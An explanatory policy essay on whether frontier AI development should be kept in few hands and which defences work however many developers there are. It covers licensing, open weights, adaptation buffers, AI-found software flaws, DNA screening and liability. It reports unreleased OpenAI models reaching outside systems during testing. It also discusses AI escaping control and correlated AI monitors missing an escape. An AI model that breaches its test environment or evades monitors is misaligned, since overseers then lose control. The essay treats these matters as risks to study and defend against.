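By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not agreed to slow AI development. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they had set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

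The channel could be useful if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country, since an early warning might keep the victim from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But two days before the leaders met again in November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier channel, which began with talks in Geneva in 2024, didn't continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

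Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on basic safety measures. On the same day, however, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

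Senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Faisal (2026) takes these remarks from a South China Morning Post report in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. They are firmer than the scepticism that Zhuang found among Chinese experts, though advisers don't set government policy.

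Distrust of American motives is part of the reason. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave them some grounds for this in September when he said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei's plan also treats the American lead as something to protect.

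Smaller agreements look more achievable. A Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety China's *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about incidents. These suggestions are close to the start of MIRI's staged plan, which calls for transparency and building confidence before it limits anything. Such measures would also be easiest to begin while only two countries have frontier developers. With ten countries, governments would need 45 channels to warn each other about incidents, or one body they all trusted to pass warnings on.

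## Should the number of developers be kept small on purpose?

Some people want to keep the number of frontier developers small on purpose, because governments could reach and enforce agreements more easily if those agreements covered fewer projects. This proposal raises two questions that depend on different evidence: whether having fewer developers would be safer, and whether anyone could keep the number small as training gets cheaper.

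### Ways to keep the number small

Licensing is the mildest option. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments could require a licence to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. Some developers would fail to qualify or decide not to apply, though there would be no set maximum. A government could also forbid developers to publish the weights of their best models. The same number of organisations could still train a frontier model, but nobody else could download one.

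A more drastic option is a single national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the United States might create one without formally nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials. The government could use these powers to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

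The United States could also merge its projects with those of its allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares such a partnership with private projects and a purely national one. Belfield judges the allied project best for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, but worst for feasibility. Belfield judges the national project best only for security.

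The most detailed plan for an international project comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes Intelsat as its model, the organisation through which many countries set up the first global satellite network. The plan would work roughly as follows:

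- Members ban frontier training outside the project, which hires one or more existing companies to build AGI.
- The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, the United States would have to persuade at least five others.
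- Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights and can switch off the project's data centres, which makes it harder for the United States to take over.
- Countries that stay out but stop training frontier models get shares in the project and cheap access to its AI. Members don't trade AI products with the rest.

A global project would be harder to set up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses one as a possible way to end a halt on AI development, but warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single country that signed the agreement.

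### The case for fewer projects

Some supporters of centralisation compare building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are good AIs and others are bad. If a single bad AI can cause a catastrophe even when good ones exist, people should draw as few balls as possible. If each project has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five projects will do so, even if they aren't racing.

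Others think a single success could save everyone, because a project that solved alignment could share the solution or use its AI to check other companies' models. If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, there is a 92% chance that at least one does, but only a 1% chance that all five do. With one project, both chances are 40%. So five projects are much better than one if one success is enough, and much worse if one failure is fatal. One success may be enough while AI is fairly weak, but one failure may be fatal once AI can design weapons that nobody can defend against.

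Merging projects would also remove some of the pressure to cut corners. In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, merging the four Western projects would reduce the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%. The remaining risk comes from the race between the merged project and the Chinese one.

A single project would also be easier to inspect. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject each new model, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint, and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. It would be much easier to find enough experts for one such board than for twenty.

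Finally, thieves would have fewer places to steal from. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one project. If there were three projects and the agency had to divide its efforts, its chance against each might fall to 33%, but it would still have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Three projects would be safer than one only if the agency's chance against each fell below 21%.

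### Forethought's analysis of a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, examines how merging the Western projects would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

Merging Western developers into a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have slowed separate projects without a merger. Merging would also end any race to the top on safety, including companies' scrutiny of each other's systems.

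It is unclear how merging American projects would affect the race with China. Pooling Western computing power could give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause even with a large lead.

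Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI widely and cheaply, so everyone else would be weaker in comparison. It would also work more closely with the US government, because a president can give more attention to one project than to five.

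Good design could limit some of this. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But while competition forces a company to sell good products, only policy would hold the project to these limits, and its managers could abandon them once they were powerful enough. Forethought had not seen a plan that seemed nearly strong enough to prevent this.

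The effect on information security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to do it, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than they did. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the most skill and would have an even stronger motive to steal them after a merger. The government could also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

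Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It thinks having a good version of either arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several, so it would rather improve both than push for a merger.

That best guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape control. The note puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who puts it at 50% could agree with the note about every mechanism and still prefer a single project. The 2026 plan for an international project is more favourable to centralisation, though also tentative. Its divided weights and off switches are partly a response to the earlier worry that nothing would stop a single project from ignoring the rules, but Forethought still lists the concentration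 of power among its main doubts.

### Is strict regulation a form of centralisation?

A commenter on the 2024 note objected that regulation strict enough to stop several projects from racing would itself be centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train which models and how. One of the note's authors replied that they use "centralisation" only for a world where a single project does all the pretraining.

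The disagreement is partly about whether strict regulation counts as centralisation. If it does, most of the safety benefits Forethought hopes to get from several well-regulated projects also require a powerful central authority. The authority could slow every project down at once, which is the main attraction of a merger. But it wouldn't own the AI, and several companies would still have their own models and experts, which makes it harder for anyone to hide a model that is secretly loyal to one person.

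### Who would control the remaining developers?

The worst outcome critics of centralisation fear is a permanent seizure of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how armies and government offices run by loyal AI could put almost all power in the hands of one country, company or person. Whoever led them would not have to worry about human soldiers and officials refusing orders, as leaders do now. A country or company could also make a temporary lead permanent by buying up scarce minerals or shaping regulation in its favour. One paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if AI improved itself quickly enough.

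Concentration doesn't make any of this certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to explain why courts, elections and other ways of correcting abuses would fail. It adds that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe either.

Independent companies can set limits on how a government uses their AI, as a dispute in early 2026 shows. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic could set its own conditions because it was separate from the government. The managers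 of a government project would have much less room to refuse.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks licensing would concentrate power even without a merger. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responds to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues with roughly this argument:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
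2. A regulator that insists on a guarantee can therefore let most people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People inside the few licensed companies still have the full model, which can do far more.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have power over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.
5. Others will then try to steal the weights, or get themselves into positions of power at the companies that have them. Weights are easy to copy, so some will succeed.

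Howard argues that stolen copies would spread the power to criminals, governments and rich companies, while people who obeyed the law would be left with the restricted service. So he doesn't think the last step weakens the one before it.

Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, for instance by requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This claim became much harder to defend in 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models reached outside systems during testing. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043. Leading companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research. But the argument about power doesn't depend on either claim, and faster progress makes it more urgent.

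### Licensing in practice

The United States has recently tried something close to licensing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). Ten days later, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government issued a directive restricting access to the model (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

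According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and even the administration didn't seem to know. The government had still not published its framework by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government said it feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was really punishing Anthropic for the dispute over military use.

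Even if that suspicion is wrong, a government that can block a company's products without published rules has a lot of power over the company. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, including changes to what models say. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Published standards and a right of appeal would help provide that protection.

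These events are better evidence about the abuse of licensing than about its safety benefits. The restrictions affected who could use finished models but didn't reduce the number of companies that could train them.

### Should developers be free to publish weights?

Open weights are the main alternative for people who distrust a small group of developers. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal workings and retrain it, which a chat service doesn't allow. Howard quotes Stanford and Princeton researchers who argue that outside experts can find security flaws more easily in open models than in closed ones, and that relying on a few developers creates single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks used the same closed model, one flaw could affect them all.

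Open models are also valuable to countries that can't afford to train their own. A company in India that relies on an American service could lose access because of a decision in Washington, but it would keep any model weights it had already downloaded. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, calls the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer countries.

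The case for restricting weights is that attackers can download published weights and remove the safeguards. Howard replies that most people are not malicious, so more people would use powerful models to protect others than to harm them. But the number of people on each side matters less than how much damage one attacker can do. When programmers repair a flaw in widely used software, one repair can protect everyone who installs it, but even thousands of well-meaning biologists may not be able to stop a pathogen that one person has released.

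Forethought suggests a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which the leading developer would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. If the compute used in training grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the models sold would be about eight months behind the best one. This would limit the leader's advantage without giving everyone the newest capabilities, but it would also keep more developers close to the frontier.

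### Could the number stay small?

High costs may keep the number of frontier developers small without government action. Belfield expects a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which few organisations could afford. But Forethought doubts that high costs would leave only one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both make a profit.

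Belfield says the case for an allied project would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could train large models across scattered sites. Algorithms have improved a great deal, though the need for computing to run experiments still favours the richest developers.

It is much harder to limit how many developers can reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls about 8.5-fold a year, the faster of the estimates given earlier. The same model would cost $14 million in two years and about $190,000 in four. A government that wanted only one project to have this capability would have to police a few giant companies at first, and eventually thousands of small ones.

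This is a particular problem for an exclusive project that plans to pause. After a two-year pause, outsiders could catch up for a small fraction of what the project spent, unless the ban on outside training held everywhere.

One country's restrictions may also increase demand for foreign models. RANE warns that American limits on releases could help Chinese companies win customers abroad, and The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's control makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive. The Cairo Review doesn't expect either government to take over its leading companies soon, because an American takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation and the constitution, and a Chinese one could drive away the researchers who made the companies successful. It expects Washington to demand more access and control but leave the companies in private hands, which would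 not reduce their number.

A narrower monopoly might be easier to maintain. Another paper in Forethought's series suggests that an international project should have exclusive rights only to the most dangerous capabilities, above all automated AI research, and let companies develop helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies would then have less to gain by breaking the ban. But the paper leaves open whether developers can separate the two kinds of capability, and a general-purpose model that is good at forecasting may also be good at AI research.

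## Which safety measures work however many developers there are?

Governments and companies could accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and prepare for it, instead of trying to keep them in a few hands. Most such measures target something other than AI developers, such as the software a hacker would attack or the company that would sell DNA to a terrorist. They should keep working as the number of developers grows, although some need time to put in place before the capabilities spread, which only a careful leading developer can provide.

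### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". When a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability, defenders have until that capability reaches attackers to prepare for it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. In response, Toner argues that this can't last, because any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, so governments would have to watch more and more people.

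There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while, or researchers can predict the capability before it appears. If the warning comes *w* months early, followers lag by *L* months and the defences take *t* months to build, there is enough time when

*w* + *L* ≥ *t*.

The number of developers doesn't appear in this condition, but it can affect *L*, because the buffer ends when the first careless follower arrives. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or that several threats could arrive at once.

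### What to do with the time

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide harm from AI into five steps to help find defences: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most policies for advanced AI act on the first two steps, which gets harder as more developers can build the capability, while adaptation acts on the last three.

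| Type of measure | Purpose | Example for attacks on a power grid | Example for AI that makes important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make harmful use harder or more costly | Cooperate across borders to prosecute attackers | Limit automation until the systems prove trustworthy |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing harm | Find and fix software flaws with AI | Require human approval, and audit decisions |
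| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid | Remove harmful systems from their roles |

Backup power helps a hospital withstand an AI-assisted attack, whichever company made the model. But societies often adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after people understood its dangers. They therefore want companies to release powerful models in stages, which gives everyone else more time to adapt.

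Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, put more weight on adaptation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, so restricting access to models gains only months.
2. To gain more, governments would have to control open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps even where researchers may work.
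3. All of this protection could still fail at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.
4. Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, spreads the defences across society, so no single breakthrough defeats them all.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find flaws far faster than people can. Defenders have benefited from these programs more than attackers have, because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers took down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

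Resilience also has a coordination problem, though not among developers. It needs action from thousands of organisations and from legislators, whom Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect to act quickly. However, a hospital that improves its security is safer even if other hospitals do nothing, so partial success is still worth having.

### Fixing software before followers can attack it

The best test of an adaptation buffer so far has been in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

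Closing a flaw takes four steps, and AI has sped up the first one most:

1. **Finding it.** The partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports.
2. **Checking it.** By October, Anthropic had found 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its reviewers had checked about 6,000 in six months, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that rate, the other 23,000 would take almost two years.
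3. **Writing a fix.** This took two weeks on average for serious flaws. Some of the volunteers who maintain open-source projects asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.
4. **Installing the fix.** The median time was 107 days, or 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, takes these figures from a report by the credit-rating firm Moody's, which used data from before Mythos Preview.

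If reviewers check a flaw immediately, writing the fix takes about 14 days and installing it about 107, for a total of 121 days, or four months. Half of such flaws would take longer. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber capability. That lag is just long enough to fix a typical flaw that is checked immediately, but much too short for most flaws still waiting for review.

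The results fit this estimate. Seven months into the programme, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, with only 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In a later count, 629 of 5,087 flaws (12%) had confirmed fixes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

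Organisations that fix their own code seem to do much better. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. The buffer was therefore more useful to companies with security staff than to volunteers whose code those companies may rely on.

In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it about as capable as Mythos Preview, which would make the buffer four months long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag, which would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

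By either estimate, GLM-5.3 is good enough to cause trouble. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested it on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, and GLM-5.3 used this to break into all six versions they tried. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took under two days, though the whole project cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Both browsers now release updates weekly, which may be too slow.

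There has been disruption but no catastrophe. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that people had disclosed over 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that hurried fixes may have caused failures at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used very few of the flaws that AI had found. Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from April, but became more nervous after a wave of serious flaws in October. It is hard to tell how much the defenders' head start helped to prevent a catastrophe and how much the danger was smaller than people feared.

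On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network in every completed attempt. The network had much stronger security than earlier test networks, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make custom DNA can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. A terrorist with instructions for a biological weapon from an AI model would still need the physical material, so screening works equally well whether five developers or five hundred have a model that could write them.

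Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had said early that year that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has since found that models outperform PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems, and that open models are four to eight months behind the frontier. If that general lag also holds for biology, a buffer that began in early 2025 was over by the end of the year.

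American screening rules were due to take 18 months, much longer than that. President Biden ordered them in October 2023, and from April 2025 buyers with federal funding were supposed to use only companies that screen. With a lag of four to eight months, the work had to start 10 to 14 months before the capability appeared. It did start early enough, and the problem was politics rather than a short lag. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan were still listing better screening among the things to do in 2026.

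How well screening works depends on the number of DNA suppliers, not the number of AI developers. If nineteen out of twenty suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can go to the twentieth. A law covering every supplier in a country helps, but attackers could still order from foreign suppliers or use machines that make DNA in their own laboratories. Stockpiling protective equipment and producing vaccines faster, which Toner also suggests, would help even when screening fails.

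### Alignment methods that anyone can use

Followers can also make their models safer with published methods. They are most likely to do so if a method is cheap and improves the product. Training on human feedback, where a model learns to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, met both conditions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that this step took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and that people preferred the resulting answers to GPT-3's. Other chatbot developers soon adopted the method.

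Suppose each of fifty developers has a 2% chance of losing control of an AI and causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. A method that cut each developer's risk to 0.2% would reduce the overall chance to about 10% if everyone used it. If five developers refused, the overall chance would be 17%, still a large improvement. Unlike a pause, the method is useful even if some developers don't adopt it.

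This works only if the method works on the most dangerous systems, and nobody yet knows whether today's methods will. It also does little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards with further training.

### Liability

Liability law makes developers pay for harm they cause. It applies to each developer separately, so they don't have to trust one another or sign an agreement, and a new developer doesn't reduce what the others owe.

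The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent if the developer couldn't pay the damages. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Preventing this would be worth up to $1 billion a year to society. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A company worth $500 billion could pay in full, so it would have a reason to spend up to $1 billion a year. Liability therefore becomes less effective as the number of developers grows if the new ones are small companies.

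One solution is to require insurance, though no insurer is likely to cover the largest catastrophes. The law professor Gabriel Weil has also proposed that courts award extra damages, while the company can still pay them, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

A foreign developer may have no property that a court can seize, and its own government may refuse to enforce a judgment against it. If somebody publishes a model anonymously, there is no one to sue. Even when every developer is known, a victim may not be able to prove whose model the attacker used, and this gets harder as similar models multiply. American courts have occasionally divided the damages by market share in such cases, as California's Supreme Court allowed in 1980 for a drug that many companies had made. Dividing damages this way would be difficult for models that people download for free.

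### Can many safe AI systems contain a few dangerous ones?

All of these measures let some attacks or accidents through. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the rest of the world can use its own AI to contain the damage.

Amodei argues that AI will be among the best defences against dangerous AI. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes one such defence, in which models could learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything suspicious, such as a phishing email or a malicious DNA design. If most AI systems are well behaved, defenders should have more total computing power than attackers and be able to get the best models first and inspect their own systems from the inside.

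Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper, is the opposing case. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in ten million tried to use such a bomb, there would be about 800 attackers worldwide, and defences that stopped 99% of them would still let eight through.

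Bostrom doesn't claim to know that such a technology exists. But the example shows why defenders need a way to block the attack or repair the damage, even if good systems outnumber bad ones.

For misuse, this suggests treating each kind of attack separately. Cyberattacks mostly do limited damage, and defenders can fix flaws and restore systems, so resilience can work reasonably well even as more people gain access to capable models. Biological attacks could do far more damage, but attackers have to obtain materials and equipment, so defenders have other chances to stop them. If an attack were cheap, catastrophic and impossible to block, the remaining options would be restricting access to the technology or the close surveillance that Toner wants to avoid.

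Loss of control is harder to prepare for in this way. With misuse, a careful developer can have a dangerous capability for months before an attacker does. But an AI may first escape control inside the leading company, in which case the time other developers need to catch up provides no buffer. Any preparation has to rely on warning signs from weaker models. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover AI takeover.

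The defending systems might also share the fault they are supposed to guard against. Suppose ten AI monitors each have a 10% chance of missing an escape. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten are copies of the same model, it could be as high as 10%. Having more developers might help, because defenders would have more kinds of model to choose from, unless the developers have all copied the same leader.

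People who expect AI to advance gradually tend to find this less worrying. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks and argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse. MIRI expects a single superintelligence to defeat any defence based on resilience.

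### A careful developer has to get there first

Adaptation buffers depend on the number of developers. Defenders have time to prepare only if the first developer to reach a dangerous capability holds it back and tells them about it. If that developer instead publishes its weights immediately, attackers and defenders start at the same time.

If four developers are careful, one is careless, and all are equally likely to be first, there is an 80% chance that a careful one is first. With sixteen careless developers, the chance falls to 20%. Growth in the number of developers would matter mainly if the new ones were at the frontier rather than far behind it.

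With Mythos Preview, the buffer may have been shorter than it looked. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If Schneier is right, attackers could have used those other models from the beginning. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models.

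Sharing the information also risks leaking it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, warns that AI agents can now find a flaw from just a rumour of it. If each organisation in a programme like Glasswing had a 1% chance of leaking such a rumour, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A small group of defenders can keep a secret more easily, but it leaves out most of the hospitals, schools and volunteers who need the time.
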